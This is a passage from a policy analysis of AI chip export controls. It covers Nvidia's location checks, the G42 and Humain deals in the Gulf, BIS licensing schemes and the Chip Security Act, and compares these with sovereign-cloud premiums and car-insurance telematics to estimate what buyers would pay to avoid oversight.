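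Dishonest operators might accept the requirement too and then try to defeat it. The software is read-only, so it can't disable a stolen chip. If 100 servers stop reporting, Nvidia can ask where they are, but by then the buyer in China may have paid for them. The software deters diversion only if somebody investigates quickly and the operator still has something to lose. Huang told the Senate that no company could stop smuggling on its own.

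The requirement also does not help identify tenants. To enforce the remote-access rule, BIS will have to rely on operators' records of their customers. An operator that depends on Chinese tenants may have much more to lose from keeping honest records than from a location check.

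## The Gulf states' acceptance of oversight in return for chips

The remote-access rule made cloud operators choose between new Nvidia chips and large Chinese customers. G42, a state-backed AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), faced a similar choice in 2023 and sided with the United States. Humain, owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, later got American chips on similar terms. Both governments wanted the purchases, so neither company faced a state veto like the one that kept most licensed H200s out of China.

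### Quotas, approvals and deliveries

G42 cut its business ties with Chinese firms in November 2023 and built its data centres in the UAE entirely from Western hardware, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). Five months later Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in the company. ThePrint reports that Microsoft also planned to supply chips and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) and that G42 had already said it was accepting constraints from Washington.

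A much larger offer followed in May 2025, when President Trump visited the Gulf. The UAE could reportedly import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with 20% going to G42, according to Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*. The US and the UAE also announced a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt site that G42 is building for OpenAI.

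Washington then approved far fewer chips than the headline figure suggested.

| Date | Buyer | Chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | All buyers in the UAE | 500,000 a year, 2025–2027 | Reported quota |
| September 2025 | Microsoft, for the UAE | Over 60,000 | Licensed |
| November 2025 | G42 | Up to 35,000 | Authorised; first batch arrived by May 2026 |
| November 2025 | Humain | Up to 35,000 | Authorised; some arrived in December 2025 |
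| October 2026 | Humain | About 27,000 | Planned in phases from late 2026 |
| November 2026 | Buyers in Qatar | Up to 300,000 through 2028 | Reported ceiling; no confirmed sale |

The Microsoft figure is from Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025), and the Qatari one is from iFynx's *Qatar’s 300,000 AI Chips* (2026). The two November 2025 authorisations are the most reliable figures, because the Commerce Department announced them. They were small compared with the companies' plans. On the day of its approval, Humain said it intended to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips (Hancock, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, 2026).

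Deliveries are harder to count. The UAE's ambassador in Washington announced the country's first shipment in May 2026 but did not say how many chips it contained. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that only this "first batch" had reached G42 by July.

That month BIS removed the limit on G42. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lets the UAE government, G42, the Emirati company Core42 and eight American companies receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence. For G42 and Core42, this permission expires on 6 April 2027 unless they "become U.S. companies" or BIS renews it.

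By then the main obstacles were physical. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and the government is redesigning the Abu Dhabi campus as a network of smaller sites, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*. Stargate UAE was still under construction in mid-November. Humain's latest plan involves fewer chips than Washington authorised a year earlier. Neither company would gain much from a larger quota until it has data centre space for the chips.

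### What the buyers agreed to

The November 2025 approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). Nine months later, two House Democrats were still asking the Commerce Department for the text of any agreements with the UAE, in a letter from the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove (2026). Most of what outsiders know about the security measures comes from G42.

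G42 says that it follows American cybersecurity standards, screens staff, restricts access and keeps continuous logs. It bars Chinese nationals from working in its data centres, and it tracks changes in computing activity that might suggest a customer is training a dangerously large model. G42 itself, then, monitors how much computing its customers do and, roughly, what kind.

In February 2026 G42 offered to add location checks and cryptographic tracking of computing jobs, which would give American officials a "common operating picture" of how it used the chips, according to Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*. Combs (2026) reports in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* that Jacob Helberg, an undersecretary of state, described the scheme to Congress as a voluntary pilot. The pilot would disclose much more than Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence.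 But in April the State Department said that G42 and its partners were still "exploring" the idea.

The UAE also set limits. After the Microsoft deal, its ambassador blocked a House committee's staff from meeting G42, according to a committee spokesperson quoted in WebJosh's *UAE blocks meetings between AI firm G42 and U.S. congressional staffers*. In the March 2026 talks, Emirati officials said they wanted to align with American standards while preserving the country's "sovereign decision-making".

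American companies will run much of the hardware. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate Stargate UAE, and four-fifths of the reported quota was for buyers other than G42, mainly American ones. In Saudi Arabia, 50 of the 84 megawatts in Humain's October 2026 plan are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). American law binds American operators directly, which gives Washington some oversight without any device on the chip.

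The UAE also promised to match its investment in domestic AI data centres with investment in American ones. In October 2025 the US government approved chips for American companies operating in the UAE only after the Emiratis had agreed to reciprocal investments. So the UAE received no subsidy for accepting oversight and had to commit its own money as well.

G42 probably gave up little by accepting some of the conditions. Semafor reports that G42's security system arose partly in response to the Cloud Act, a 2018 American law that lets US investigators demand data that American companies hold abroad. The UAE saw such laws as a threat to its control over its own data. G42 therefore had its own reasons to build well-guarded data centres, and could later present them to Washington as a safeguard against China.

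### Whether this counts as monitoring

Critics think the conditions were too weak or ended too soon. The two House Democrats wrote that the Commerce Department had shown no evidence that the UAE had fully ended its cooperation with China on AI. A minority staff report from the Senate Banking Committee states that American intelligence officials had reportedly caught G42 providing technology used to improve Chinese missiles.

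Just Security objects mainly to the July 2026 rule. The earlier licences imposed security conditions and limited Chinese companies' remote access, and those terms lapsed for G42 when it stopped needing a licence. Just Security sees no new Emirati security commitments in return. The November remote-access rule, which applies worldwide, has since closed part of this gap.

Officials reply that they checked G42 carefully. Helberg told Congress that the government had done "very thorough due diligence" and that the UAE had taken verifiable steps to address concerns about China, according to MEXC's *Washington praises G42 safeguards for advanced AI chips* (2026). BIS says it has an export control officer in the UAE and that its bans on certain uses and users still apply. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) adds that Emirati companies not on the approved list still need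 licences.

These replies give reasons to trust G42 but don't show how much Washington could see. If the critics are right about the July rule, the mandatory conditions on G42's 35,000 chips lasted about eight months, and G42 received one batch of unknown size in that time. This is weak evidence that a state will accept close monitoring for years.

The approvals may also have had other causes. A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, G42's chairman and the UAE's national security adviser, bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency firm that President Trump's sons co-founded, days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Helberg rejected suggestions of improper conduct and said that the administration wanted to export chips anyway. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's support in the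 war with Iran as another reason for the July rule. If favours like these helped to secure the chips, oversight was only part of what the UAE gave in return.

### Gains and costs per server

The UAE's pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States costs it whatever it loses by investing there instead of in its next-best option, because it keeps the assets it buys. Its American investments also include aviation, metals and energy. Dividing the pledge by the 1.5 million chips in the three-year quota is therefore a poor way to price the deal. It gives about $7.5 million per eight-chip server, more than twice the highest asking price in Shenzhen.

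Stargate UAE allows a better estimate. A rack of 72 GB300s, the Blackwell systems planned for the site, uses about 140 kilowatts, according to a TrendForce figure in Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025). One gigawatt could therefore power about 514,000 chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) projects a capital cost of $37.9 billion for the full gigawatt, so eight chips and their share of the site cost:

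$37.9 billion ÷ 514,000 × 8 ≈ $590,000

If the UAE matches this dollar for dollar, it also invests $590,000 in the United States. If that money earns two percentage points a year less than it could have earned elsewhere, the UAE loses about $60,000 over five years.

| Item | Dollars per eight chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Four years' rent | 1,010,000 | Half the November 2026 American rate; the halving is a guess |
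| Capital cost | −590,000 | Projection by Epoch AI, chip count from TrendForce's power figure |
| Lower return on American investments | −60,000 | Guess; could be zero |
| Security and reporting | −30,000 | Guess, at 5% of capital cost |
| Remainder | 330,000 | Before electricity and staff |

None of the dollar figures is firm. G42 may also have lost money by waiting six months after its approval for the first shipment. Eight B300s rented for about $160,000 per six months at the end of 2025, but G42 would have lost much of that income anyway if the buildings weren't ready.

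The remainder has to cover all the unpriced drawbacks, including lost Chinese business and dependence on Washington. If G42's only alternative was to have no advanced chips, the deal would still have been worthwhile with a loss from being monitored, *m*, as high as $330,000 per server. If G42 could have made $200,000 per server with unmonitored chips, *m* was at most $130,000. In either case, a government that wants a national AI industry for reasons other than profit could have tolerated a larger *m*.

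### Large quota or weak alternatives

On one reading, the UAE had real alternatives, but a large enough chip quota outweighed them. The country kept broad economic ties with China, G42 had a history with Huawei, and Emirati money could go elsewhere. MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investor, has put more money into a Paris data centre built around the French developer Mistral. The February 2026 tracking plan fits this reading best. In October 2025, while G42 was still waiting for approval, Semafor wrote that the company had few security upgrades left to offer. Four months later, with 35,000 chips approved and many more in prospect, G42 volunteered the tracking plan, which was a much more intrusive check.

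The other reading is that the UAE would have accepted almost any tolerable conditions because nothing else came close to Nvidia's chips. Semafor lists AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm as alternative suppliers for G42, but all three are American, so buying from them would not have freed G42 from American export controls. Humain also runs AMD systems. Chinese chips were outside the American controls, but even Chinese developers preferred Nvidia's.

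The timing supports this second reading, at least for the biggest concession, G42's break with its Chinese partners. G42 made that break 18 months before the 500,000-chip quota, when it was trying to secure any reliable American supply. The size of the quota therefore can't explain the break, though it may explain the later offer of tracking.

The terms of any Chinese offers would help settle the matter. Suppose Huawei had offered G42 100,000 chips in 2025, with early delivery and no conditions, and G42 had turned them down for 35,000 monitored Nvidia chips. G42 would have chosen the monitored chips over a serious alternative, although an analyst would still have to adjust for the chips' performance. Turning down a few thousand older chips would show almost nothing. Purchases matter as much as refusals. If Humain bought Huawei chips for sensitive government work and Nvidia chips for commercial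 customers, it would be accepting monitoring only where monitoring mattered little to it.

Under the July rule, G42 can buy the same chips without the old licence conditions, so what it does now should also help show why it offered tracking. If it drops the tracking plan, it probably offered tracking only to get chips. If it goes ahead, it may not mind being tracked, or it may be trying to keep Washington's goodwill, which it needs until April 2027.

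Saudi Arabia may provide a cleaner test. According to Just Security, it will probably seek the treatment that the UAE received. If Washington let Humain choose whether to accept the reporting conditions, and offered the same number of chips equally fast either way, what the Saudis gave up to avoid the conditions would roughly measure how much they value avoiding oversight.

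## Faster licences and larger quotas for ordinary commercial buyers

G42 and Humain could bargain with Washington because they had government backing. A private cloud company in Malaysia or Poland usually can't negotiate the terms in the general export rules. Since 2024, American officials and researchers have designed several sets of terms that would give such companies easier access to chips in return for verification. There is hardly any evidence of how many companies accepted, so the best way to estimate the value of these offers is to compare what companies would earn from earlier delivery with what the checks would cost.

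### Four offers of easier access

In October 2024 BIS extended its Validated End User programme to data centres. Suppliers could send controlled chips to an approved data centre without applying for a licence each time. The operator had to tell BIS about its owners, customers and security, and let American officials inspect the site. Approved data centres must also keep inventory logs and report to BIS every six months, according to Avellar. It is unclear how many operators obtained this status. Operators had only about three months to apply before a much larger scheme changed the terms.

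That scheme was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. It sorted countries into three tiers, listed in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The rule placed few limits on eighteen allies and shut out China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Every other country got a quota of 790 million units of total processing performance, or about 50,000 H100s, shared among all its buyers.

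A company in the middle tier could avoid its country's quota by becoming a National Validated End User, a status that the White House said would let it buy up to 320,000 advanced GPUs over two years. The company had to be able to show that its chips had not left the approved country, and BIS named timing-based location checks as one way to do so, according to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a 2025 proposal by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, middle-tier buyers could get better access but never the access that allies had, while countries like China were shut out.

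Smaller companies would have had little reason to apply, because the Diffusion Rule also let each firm in the middle tier buy about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Burga values that allowance at $42.5 million and warns that smugglers could have exploited it by setting up shell companies for a few thousand dollars each. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, so no company had to decide whether a larger quota was worth undergoing the check.

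Burga proposed cutting the allowance to 200 H100s a year for firms in places with a higher risk of diversion, including India, Malaysia and Singapore. These firms could still buy 1,700 if the chips had a security certificate from BIS. The chip maker would apply once for each chip model and could qualify by offering location checks.

For a company that wants B300s, the two limits come to about 59 and 498 chips a year, a difference of 55 eight-chip servers. If each server earned $1 million in rent over four years, cost $550,000 to buy and cost another $240,000 to run, a year's extra allowance would be worth almost $12 million. It would be worth less if the company could get an ordinary licence for uncertified chips instead. The buyer's formula gives the same result whether a government adds 1,500 chips for companies that accept monitoring or takes 1,500 away from those that refuse. Burga chose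 to take them away, which would have kept total exports from rising.

The American AI Exports programme offers money instead of access. President Trump's executive order of July 2025 promised federal loans, guarantees and other support to groups of American companies that export complete packages of chips, models and software. Foreign buyers benefit if the support makes the package cheaper. A loan at two percentage points below the market rate, repaid evenly over four years, would save the buyer of a $550,000 server about $22,000. But the order requires only compliance with export controls and general security measures, not proof of where the chips are, so a buyer's participation doesn't indicate its attitude to location checks.

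| Scheme | What the buyer got | What it had to show | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Validated End User, 2024 | Chips without a licence for each shipment | Owners, customers and security; inventory logs; two reports a year | Unclear |
| National Validated End User, 2025 | Up to 320,000 GPUs over two years | That chips had not left the approved country | None, as BIS never enforced the rule |
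| Burga's proposal, 2025 | 1,700 H100s a year instead of 200 | That the chip model had a security certificate | None, as BIS did not adopt it |
| American AI Exports programme, 2025 | Possibly cheaper finance | Compliance with export controls | No evidence about monitoring |

### What a faster licence is worth

Suppose a company accepts location checks and its servers arrive 90 days sooner. At $7.19 per chip-hour, the American rate for a B300 in late November 2026, an eight-chip server could earn this much in the extra time:

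8 × $7.19 × 24 hours × 90 days ≈ $124,000

The company would keep only part of that. If customers rent the server 70% of the time, the rent falls to $87,000. Electricity, space and staff might cost $15,000. The company also pays for the server three months earlier, and three months' interest on $550,000 at 10% a year is about $14,000.

| Dollars per server for 90 days | Rent | Running costs | Interest | Gain |
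|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market rate, always rented | 124,000 | 15,000 | 14,000 | 95,000 |
| Market rate, rented 70% of the time | 87,000 | 15,000 | 14,000 | 58,000 |
| Half the market rate, always rented | 62,000 | 15,000 | 14,000 | 33,000 |

The running costs, interest rate and share of time rented are guesses. The last row is closest to a long contract with a large customer, who pays less per hour but leaves no hours unrented.

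In the middle case, each day saved is worth about $640 per server. If BIS answered in three weeks instead of six months, a Malaysian company with 500 servers on order would gain about $52 million, far more than it would cost to hire a few more licensing officers.

The calculation assumes that the company is waiting only for the licence. In November 2026 new B300 orders took 26 to 40 weeks to arrive. If the company can join Nvidia's queue while BIS considers its application, a six-month licence process causes no delay, and a faster one is worth nothing. A faster licence is worth the full amount only if Nvidia won't reserve chips for a company until it has a licence. A company whose building isn't ready also gains little from early delivery.

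When chips are this scarce, a better place in Nvidia's queue may be a stronger inducement than a faster licence. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a report in The Information that Nvidia now won't supply neoclouds until they disclose who their customers are and how much computing each one needs. Nvidia has not published these terms and declined to comment. For most cloud companies, a customer list is far more sensitive than an address. If they hand it over to get chips sooner, many of them would presumably accept a location check for the same reward. But neoclouds have few other places to buy chips, so they might comply even if they strongly objected to disclosure.

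### What verification costs

IAPS put the total cost of a software scheme at less than $1 million. Avellar cites IAPS for a larger sum, which adds $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. The larger sum comes to between $10 million and $51 million over four years.

The number of landmarks may explain part of this spread. CSET considered networks of 39 to 500 servers, according to R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026). More landmarks can narrow down a chip's position, but somebody has to maintain and protect each one.

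| Four-year cost per eight-chip server | Scheme covers 100,000 GPUs | Scheme covers 1 million GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million in total | $80 | $8 |
| $10 million in total | $800 | $80 |
| $51 million in total | $4,100 | $410 |

If the operator also needed one employee on $200,000 a year to handle the checks for every 500 servers, that would add $1,600 per server over four years. This brings the compliance cost, *c*, to about $6,000 per server on the most expensive estimate. A licence that gets the server running ten days sooner would cover that cost.

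CSET called the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial". Its researchers compared methods by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and estimating how many diverted chips each method would detect. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks in any scenario.

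False alarms could cost an honest operator more than the checks themselves. IAPS notes that a chip's response time can change when a data centre alters its network connections, which might look as though somebody had moved the chip. If Nvidia held back an operator's next delivery for a month while it investigated, the operator would lose about $19,000 per server on order, three times the four-year compliance cost. A promise to investigate quickly and keep deliveries going in the meantime might therefore win over more operators than a subsidy.

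### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would replace these voluntary offers with a requirement. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. According to CSIS, the original version would have required checks on exported chips and made exporters report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed an amended version unanimously in March 2026.

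The committee's text gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and lists several acceptable methods, including periodic audits and timing signals. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* supports the bill partly because companies could choose the method that suits them. But Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, reads the committee version in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* as leaving that choice to the Commerce Department. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a dishonest operator could prepare for them.

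Supporters now hope to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress almost always passes. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October. A month later, senators were considering adding the Chip Security Act and two other chip-security bills to it, according to Newsroom America. Rehman expected the final text in December. The Chip Security Act was still not law in early December.

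#### Whether it would work

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents companies including Nvidia and AMD, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the idea in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this".

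Nvidia's representatives never put this in writing, and the company did not answer the magazine's questions. Foster wants the bill to pass, so the account alone would be weak evidence, but it fits what Nvidia has done in public. According to Transformer, the company says its GPUs can already gather the necessary data. Less than three weeks after Foster's interview, Nvidia announced that foreign neoclouds would have to use Nvidia's own tool.

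A regulator would find it easier to check the chips of cooperative owners than to follow chips that owners resell or hide, but it has to do both. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that this would take vast infrastructure and reliable international cooperation. CSET would address the problem by making one organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it changes hands. Tech Policy Press also objects that a chip in Singapore might serve an American company's customers or an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks can't distinguish between these uses, but they can still show whether the chip has left Singapore.

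#### Whether customers would trust the chips

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that the checks could make computing less secure. Advanced chips have an isolated section that protects data even from the company running the machine and holds the keys that prove the chip's identity. Engineers could use this section to sign location messages, but the institute warns that connecting it to a network would expose it to attack, and that hackers could also target the landmark servers.

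CSET examined three ways to build the signature. Ordinary software would be the cheapest but least secure option, while new hardware would be the most secure but would not help with chips already in use. CSET recommended firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, as a compromise. The R Street Institute considers firmware the least bad choice.

The bill's supporters have replied mainly to a different fear, that the government would get control of the chips. *The Chip Security Act*, a rebuttal from the Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm, CAIS Action Fund, claims that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches and backdoors. But the passage it quotes says only that nobody may interpret the law as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that stops a chip working outside a set area. A chip maker could still add one voluntarily, and a hacker could exploit a flaw in the firmware without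 one.

A cloud company mainly needs to know whether its own customers worry about this. Suppose a server would earn $1 million in rent over four years. Getting the licence 90 days sooner is worth $58,000, or $52,000 after compliance costs. If the check drove away customers who paid 5% of the rent, the company would lose almost the whole benefit. A bank or hospital that rents chips for confidential work might be among the first to leave. Independent testing of the firmware could reduce that loss, as could CSET's proposal to have a certified third party run the landmark and reporting servers.

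#### Whether buyers would turn to other suppliers

The semiconductor association also fears that the bill would reduce exports. But according to an NBC report relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik News (2026), three companies that develop tracking technology predicted in a letter to congressional leaders that better verification would bring faster export approvals, new markets and higher sales. The companies, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, would profit from a mandate, much as Nvidia and AMD would profit from fewer restrictions.

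Neither prediction has much data behind it. No one seems to have published a measurement of how a location check changes demand for AI chips. A fall in sales to Southeast Asia after Nvidia's new requirement would not settle the question, because Washington restricted rentals to Chinese customers in the same month. Some of the missing buyers might also be smugglers, whose orders the policy is supposed to stop. Better evidence would come from comparing foreign neoclouds that had few Chinese customers with similar American ones, before and after the requirement began.

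Burga offers an encouraging precedent from encryption. In 2016 BIS exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a strict standard. All the major American cloud providers now offer services that meet the standard, and they advertise this. So companies will adopt a security measure that frees them from export rules, at least when their customers like it. Cloud companies may find a location check harder to sell than encryption, though, because it gives outsiders some information instead of keeping it from them.

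Burga also argues that broad export restrictions push buyers towards foreign suppliers. A Malaysian company might find a Chinese chip more attractive if it has to wait six months for an American licence than if its American chips only have to answer timing signals. The bill's effect on American sales therefore depends partly on whether BIS relaxes its other rules in return.

### How a mandate changes the choice

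Under a voluntary scheme, a buyer can compare a monitored B300 with an identical unmonitored one. If monitoring is mandatory on all new exports, the buyer must instead compare the monitored B300 with older stock, smuggled hardware or a chip from outside the scheme.

Suppose a company puts its loss from being monitored at $80,000 per server and its compliance cost at $6,000. If both versions of the B300 cost the same, the required inducement is $86,000. Getting a licence 90 days sooner is worth only $58,000, so the company buys the unmonitored version. After a mandate, its best unmonitored option might be an older server that leaves it $150,000 worse off than an unmonitored B300 would. The required inducement is then −$64,000, so the company buys the monitored B300 even without a reward.

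Under a mandate, the government saves the cost of an inducement, but the company is $86,000 worse off than when it could buy the unmonitored B300. The company's acceptance of monitoring also stops being useful evidence, because an analyst who counted monitored servers might conclude that hardly any buyers objected, even if every buyer had lost as much as this one.

A mandate might reduce the loss itself for some cloud companies. One of their fears is that customers will move to a competitor with unmonitored chips, which is less likely if every foreign competitor has to accept the same checks. But the committee's text applies only to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. American cloud companies could still buy unmonitored chips for data centres at home, and worried customers could rent from them.

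The same wording could make older chips a less attractive alternative. A Malaysian company might have to arrange a check before selling its used H100s to a neighbour. Nvidia's tool relies on signed replies, which the company says it supports only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, according to a Tech Times report cited by Voltgrid News. Developers have built a rudimentary timing check for the H100, but some older chips might need physical inspections, which would make them more expensive to resell.

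Burga thinks a mandate is reasonable for location checks because advanced chips already have the necessary features. For more ambitious controls, such as limits on what a chip can be used to train, Burga prefers inducements, because a law might force companies to install technology that slows their chips or costs too much.

Buyers could also try to buy unmonitored chips before a mandate takes effect. If Congress passed the Act in December 2026 and the Commerce Department took the full year, companies could import these chips until December 2027. With waits of up to 40 weeks, they would need to order by about February 2027 to be fairly sure of delivery before then. Foreign neoclouds may not get that chance, because Nvidia's own requirement could take effect first.

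## What law-abiding buyers pay to avoid oversight

There is hardly any direct evidence of what lawful owners of AI chips would pay to avoid a location check, but law-abiding buyers face similar choices in other markets where prices are known. European companies can pay extra for cloud computing that is harder for foreign governments to access, and American drivers can get a discount for letting an insurer record how they drive.

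### The price of a sovereign cloud

A sovereign cloud keeps customers' data, and control of the machines, within one legal territory. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, opened one in Germany in January 2026. AWS says it is independent of its other regions and meant for public bodies and heavily regulated industries. Only staff based in the EU run it. AWS also sells ordinary cloud services from Frankfurt, so customers can compare prices.

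tecRacer's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud (ESC)* (2026) compared six services and found that each cost about 15% more in the sovereign version. One database, for example, cost $1,660 instead of $1,444. AWS itself estimated the premium at 10–15%, according to Futurum Group's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud Debuts with Independent EU Infrastructure*, which adds that rival providers charge a similar premium.

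The exact figure depends on the exchange rate, because AWS quotes the sovereign prices in euros and the Frankfurt prices in dollars. In tecRacer's sample, the number of euros is always about 1.3% lower than the number of dollars. At the $1.163 per euro that tecRacer used, the sovereign price is:

0.987 × 1.163 ≈ 1.15 times the Frankfurt price

At $1.05 per euro, the premium would have been less than 4%. The website european.cloud may have compared euro prices with dollar prices without converting them, which could explain why it found the sovereign version slightly cheaper and could not account for the difference.

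Customers of the sovereign cloud also got less for their money. At launch it had no GPUs, only two of Amazon's own AI models, and no central login service for companies with several accounts. A company that chose it without being obliged to must have valued the protection at more than 15% of its bill. Because the cloud had no GPUs, this premium applies to ordinary computing, and AI customers might pay more or less.

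### What companies say they would pay

Bitkom, the German digital industry association, asks companies each year what drawbacks they would accept in a cloud that processes data only in Germany and protects it from foreign access. The table combines results from Bitkom's *Wirtschaft ruft nach einer deutschen Cloud* (2025) and *Deutsche Cloud* (2026). Each survey covered about 600 companies with at least 20 employees.

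| Drawback the company would accept | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Longer wait for new features | 12% | 25% |
| Worse usability or service | 6% | 17% |
| Some features missing | 8% | 14% |
| A price 10–20% higher | 7% | 12% |
| None of these | 65% | 58% |

Willingness to accept drawbacks grew quickly, but in 2026 a higher price was still the least acceptable drawback. GSMA Intelligence's *Tech sovereignty moves up the agenda* nevertheless reports that companies said they would pay 13% more on average for sovereign technology.

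The two results are hard to reconcile. Suppose that the 12% of German companies in Bitkom's survey would all pay 20% more, and that everyone else who accepted some drawback, at most 30% of companies, would pay 10% more. The average would be:

0.12 × 20% + 0.30 × 10% ≈ 5%

The surveys may have reached different kinds of companies, and "sovereign technology" covers more than cloud services. Bitkom's figure is more useful here because it concerns a specific product at a specific price.

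Respondents state even stronger preferences in surveys that name no price. heise online's *Data protection trumps price* reports that 65% of German cloud users ranked European servers and data protection above a low price in August 2025. These were consumers, and the web host Strato commissioned the poll. In a survey by OVHcloud (2026), eight in ten small and mid-sized Dutch organisations said they would prefer a European provider. OVHcloud is a European provider, so it has an interest in that answer.

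### What companies did

Companies' behaviour has lagged far behind these preferences. In Bitkom's 2026 survey, 71% of companies used an American cloud provider but only 8% wanted to, while 53% used a German provider and 91% wanted to. According to Bitkom's *Cloud Report 2026* (2026), 61% called the provider's country of origin an essential criterion, while only 40% said the same of low costs. Yet few would pay 10–20% more for a protected German service.

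Some of this gap is due to the difficulty of moving. Only about a third of cloud users had ever changed provider, and 59% named obstacles such as difficult data transfers. Forty-three percent of companies saw no European service as good as the American ones. A company that stays with an American provider may therefore care about sovereignty but care more about keeping its software running. Some may also doubt what the premium buys, since 87% said international providers' sovereign services were not transparent enough about who could access data.

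The public evidence of companies moving away from US cloud providers is mostly plans. Wondrasek (2026), in *Why 61 Percent of European CIOs Want to Reduce US Cloud Dependency*, cites a Gartner survey of 241 chief information officers in Western Europe, 61% of whom planned to rely more on local providers. Wondrasek also mentions that Airbus invited bids for a contract to move mission-critical systems. The contract is worth about €50 million over ten years, or €5 million a year, which is small for a company of Airbus's size.

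AWS publishes endorsements of its sovereign cloud from the energy company EWE and from ITZBund, which provides IT to the German federal government. EWE says only that it expects the service to become important. ITZBund attributes its interest to unusually strict regulatory demands, so its choice is weak evidence of what it would pay voluntarily. According to TCS, Gartner forecast that spending on sovereign cloud infrastructure would reach $80 billion in 2026, up 36% in a year, but some of that money presumably comes from organisations that have to meet similar rules, so the total isn't a reliable measure of voluntary spending either.

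Companies can also limit the expense by moving only their most sensitive work. In Bitkom's survey, 38% of cloud users had more than one provider. If a company pays 15% extra on a tenth of its computing, its total bill rises by 1.5%. Applying the full premium to every server a company buys would therefore overstate how much it would pay to avoid foreign oversight.

### Drivers who let an insurer watch them

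Jin and Vasserman's car-insurance study examines whether drivers accepted monitoring when it was optional. It covers customers of one large American insurer in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. New customers could plug a small device into their cars for up to six months. The device recorded how far they drove, whether they drove at night, their speed and how hard they braked.

Drivers who agreed to be monitored got an immediate discount, averaging 4.6% of the first six months' premium. Their later premiums depended on how they drove. On average they paid about 7% less at renewal than they would have without monitoring, but bad drivers could face a surcharge. Drivers who refused paid the ordinary price, which the insurer did not raise when it introduced monitoring.

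About 15% of eligible drivers completed the monitoring. Of those who started, 27% dropped out, nearly all during a two-month grace period in which the insurer told them what discount to expect. Participation has probably grown since then. EMARKETER's *Auto insurance shopping cools as switching accelerates, exposing an affordability divide* cites a LendingTree finding that 78% of American consumers knew about such programmes but 26% had enrolled in one.

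Jin and Vasserman found that monitoring changed how people drove. They compared each monitored driver's claims during and after monitoring, and used unmonitored drivers to allow for other changes over time. They estimated that drivers made 30% fewer claims while the device was recording, and that the improvement disappeared when monitoring ended.

Safer drivers were also more likely to sign up. The change in behaviour explained 64% of the difference in claims between monitored and unmonitored drivers during the first six months, and the rest came from differences the insurer could not previously see. Drivers who were riskier than their records suggested disliked monitoring more, even after the study accounted for the discounts they could expect to miss. Older and more educated drivers disliked it less.

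### How the study separates dislike from fear of a higher premium

A driver might refuse the device because being watched is unpleasant, or because a bad score would raise the premium. To separate the two, Jin and Vasserman first used claims and monitoring scores to estimate each driver's risk. They then predicted the driver's likely score, future premiums and accident costs, with and without monitoring. This let them count a dangerous driver's expected surcharge as a financial loss and exclude it from their estimate of how much drivers dislike being monitored.

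Drivers might also refuse because they can't be sure what score they will get. The study measures this aversion to risk from another decision, how much insurance cover each driver bought. If *h* is the change in a driver's money, the driver values an uncertain outcome at:

*E*[*h*] − (*γ*/2) × *E*[*h*²]

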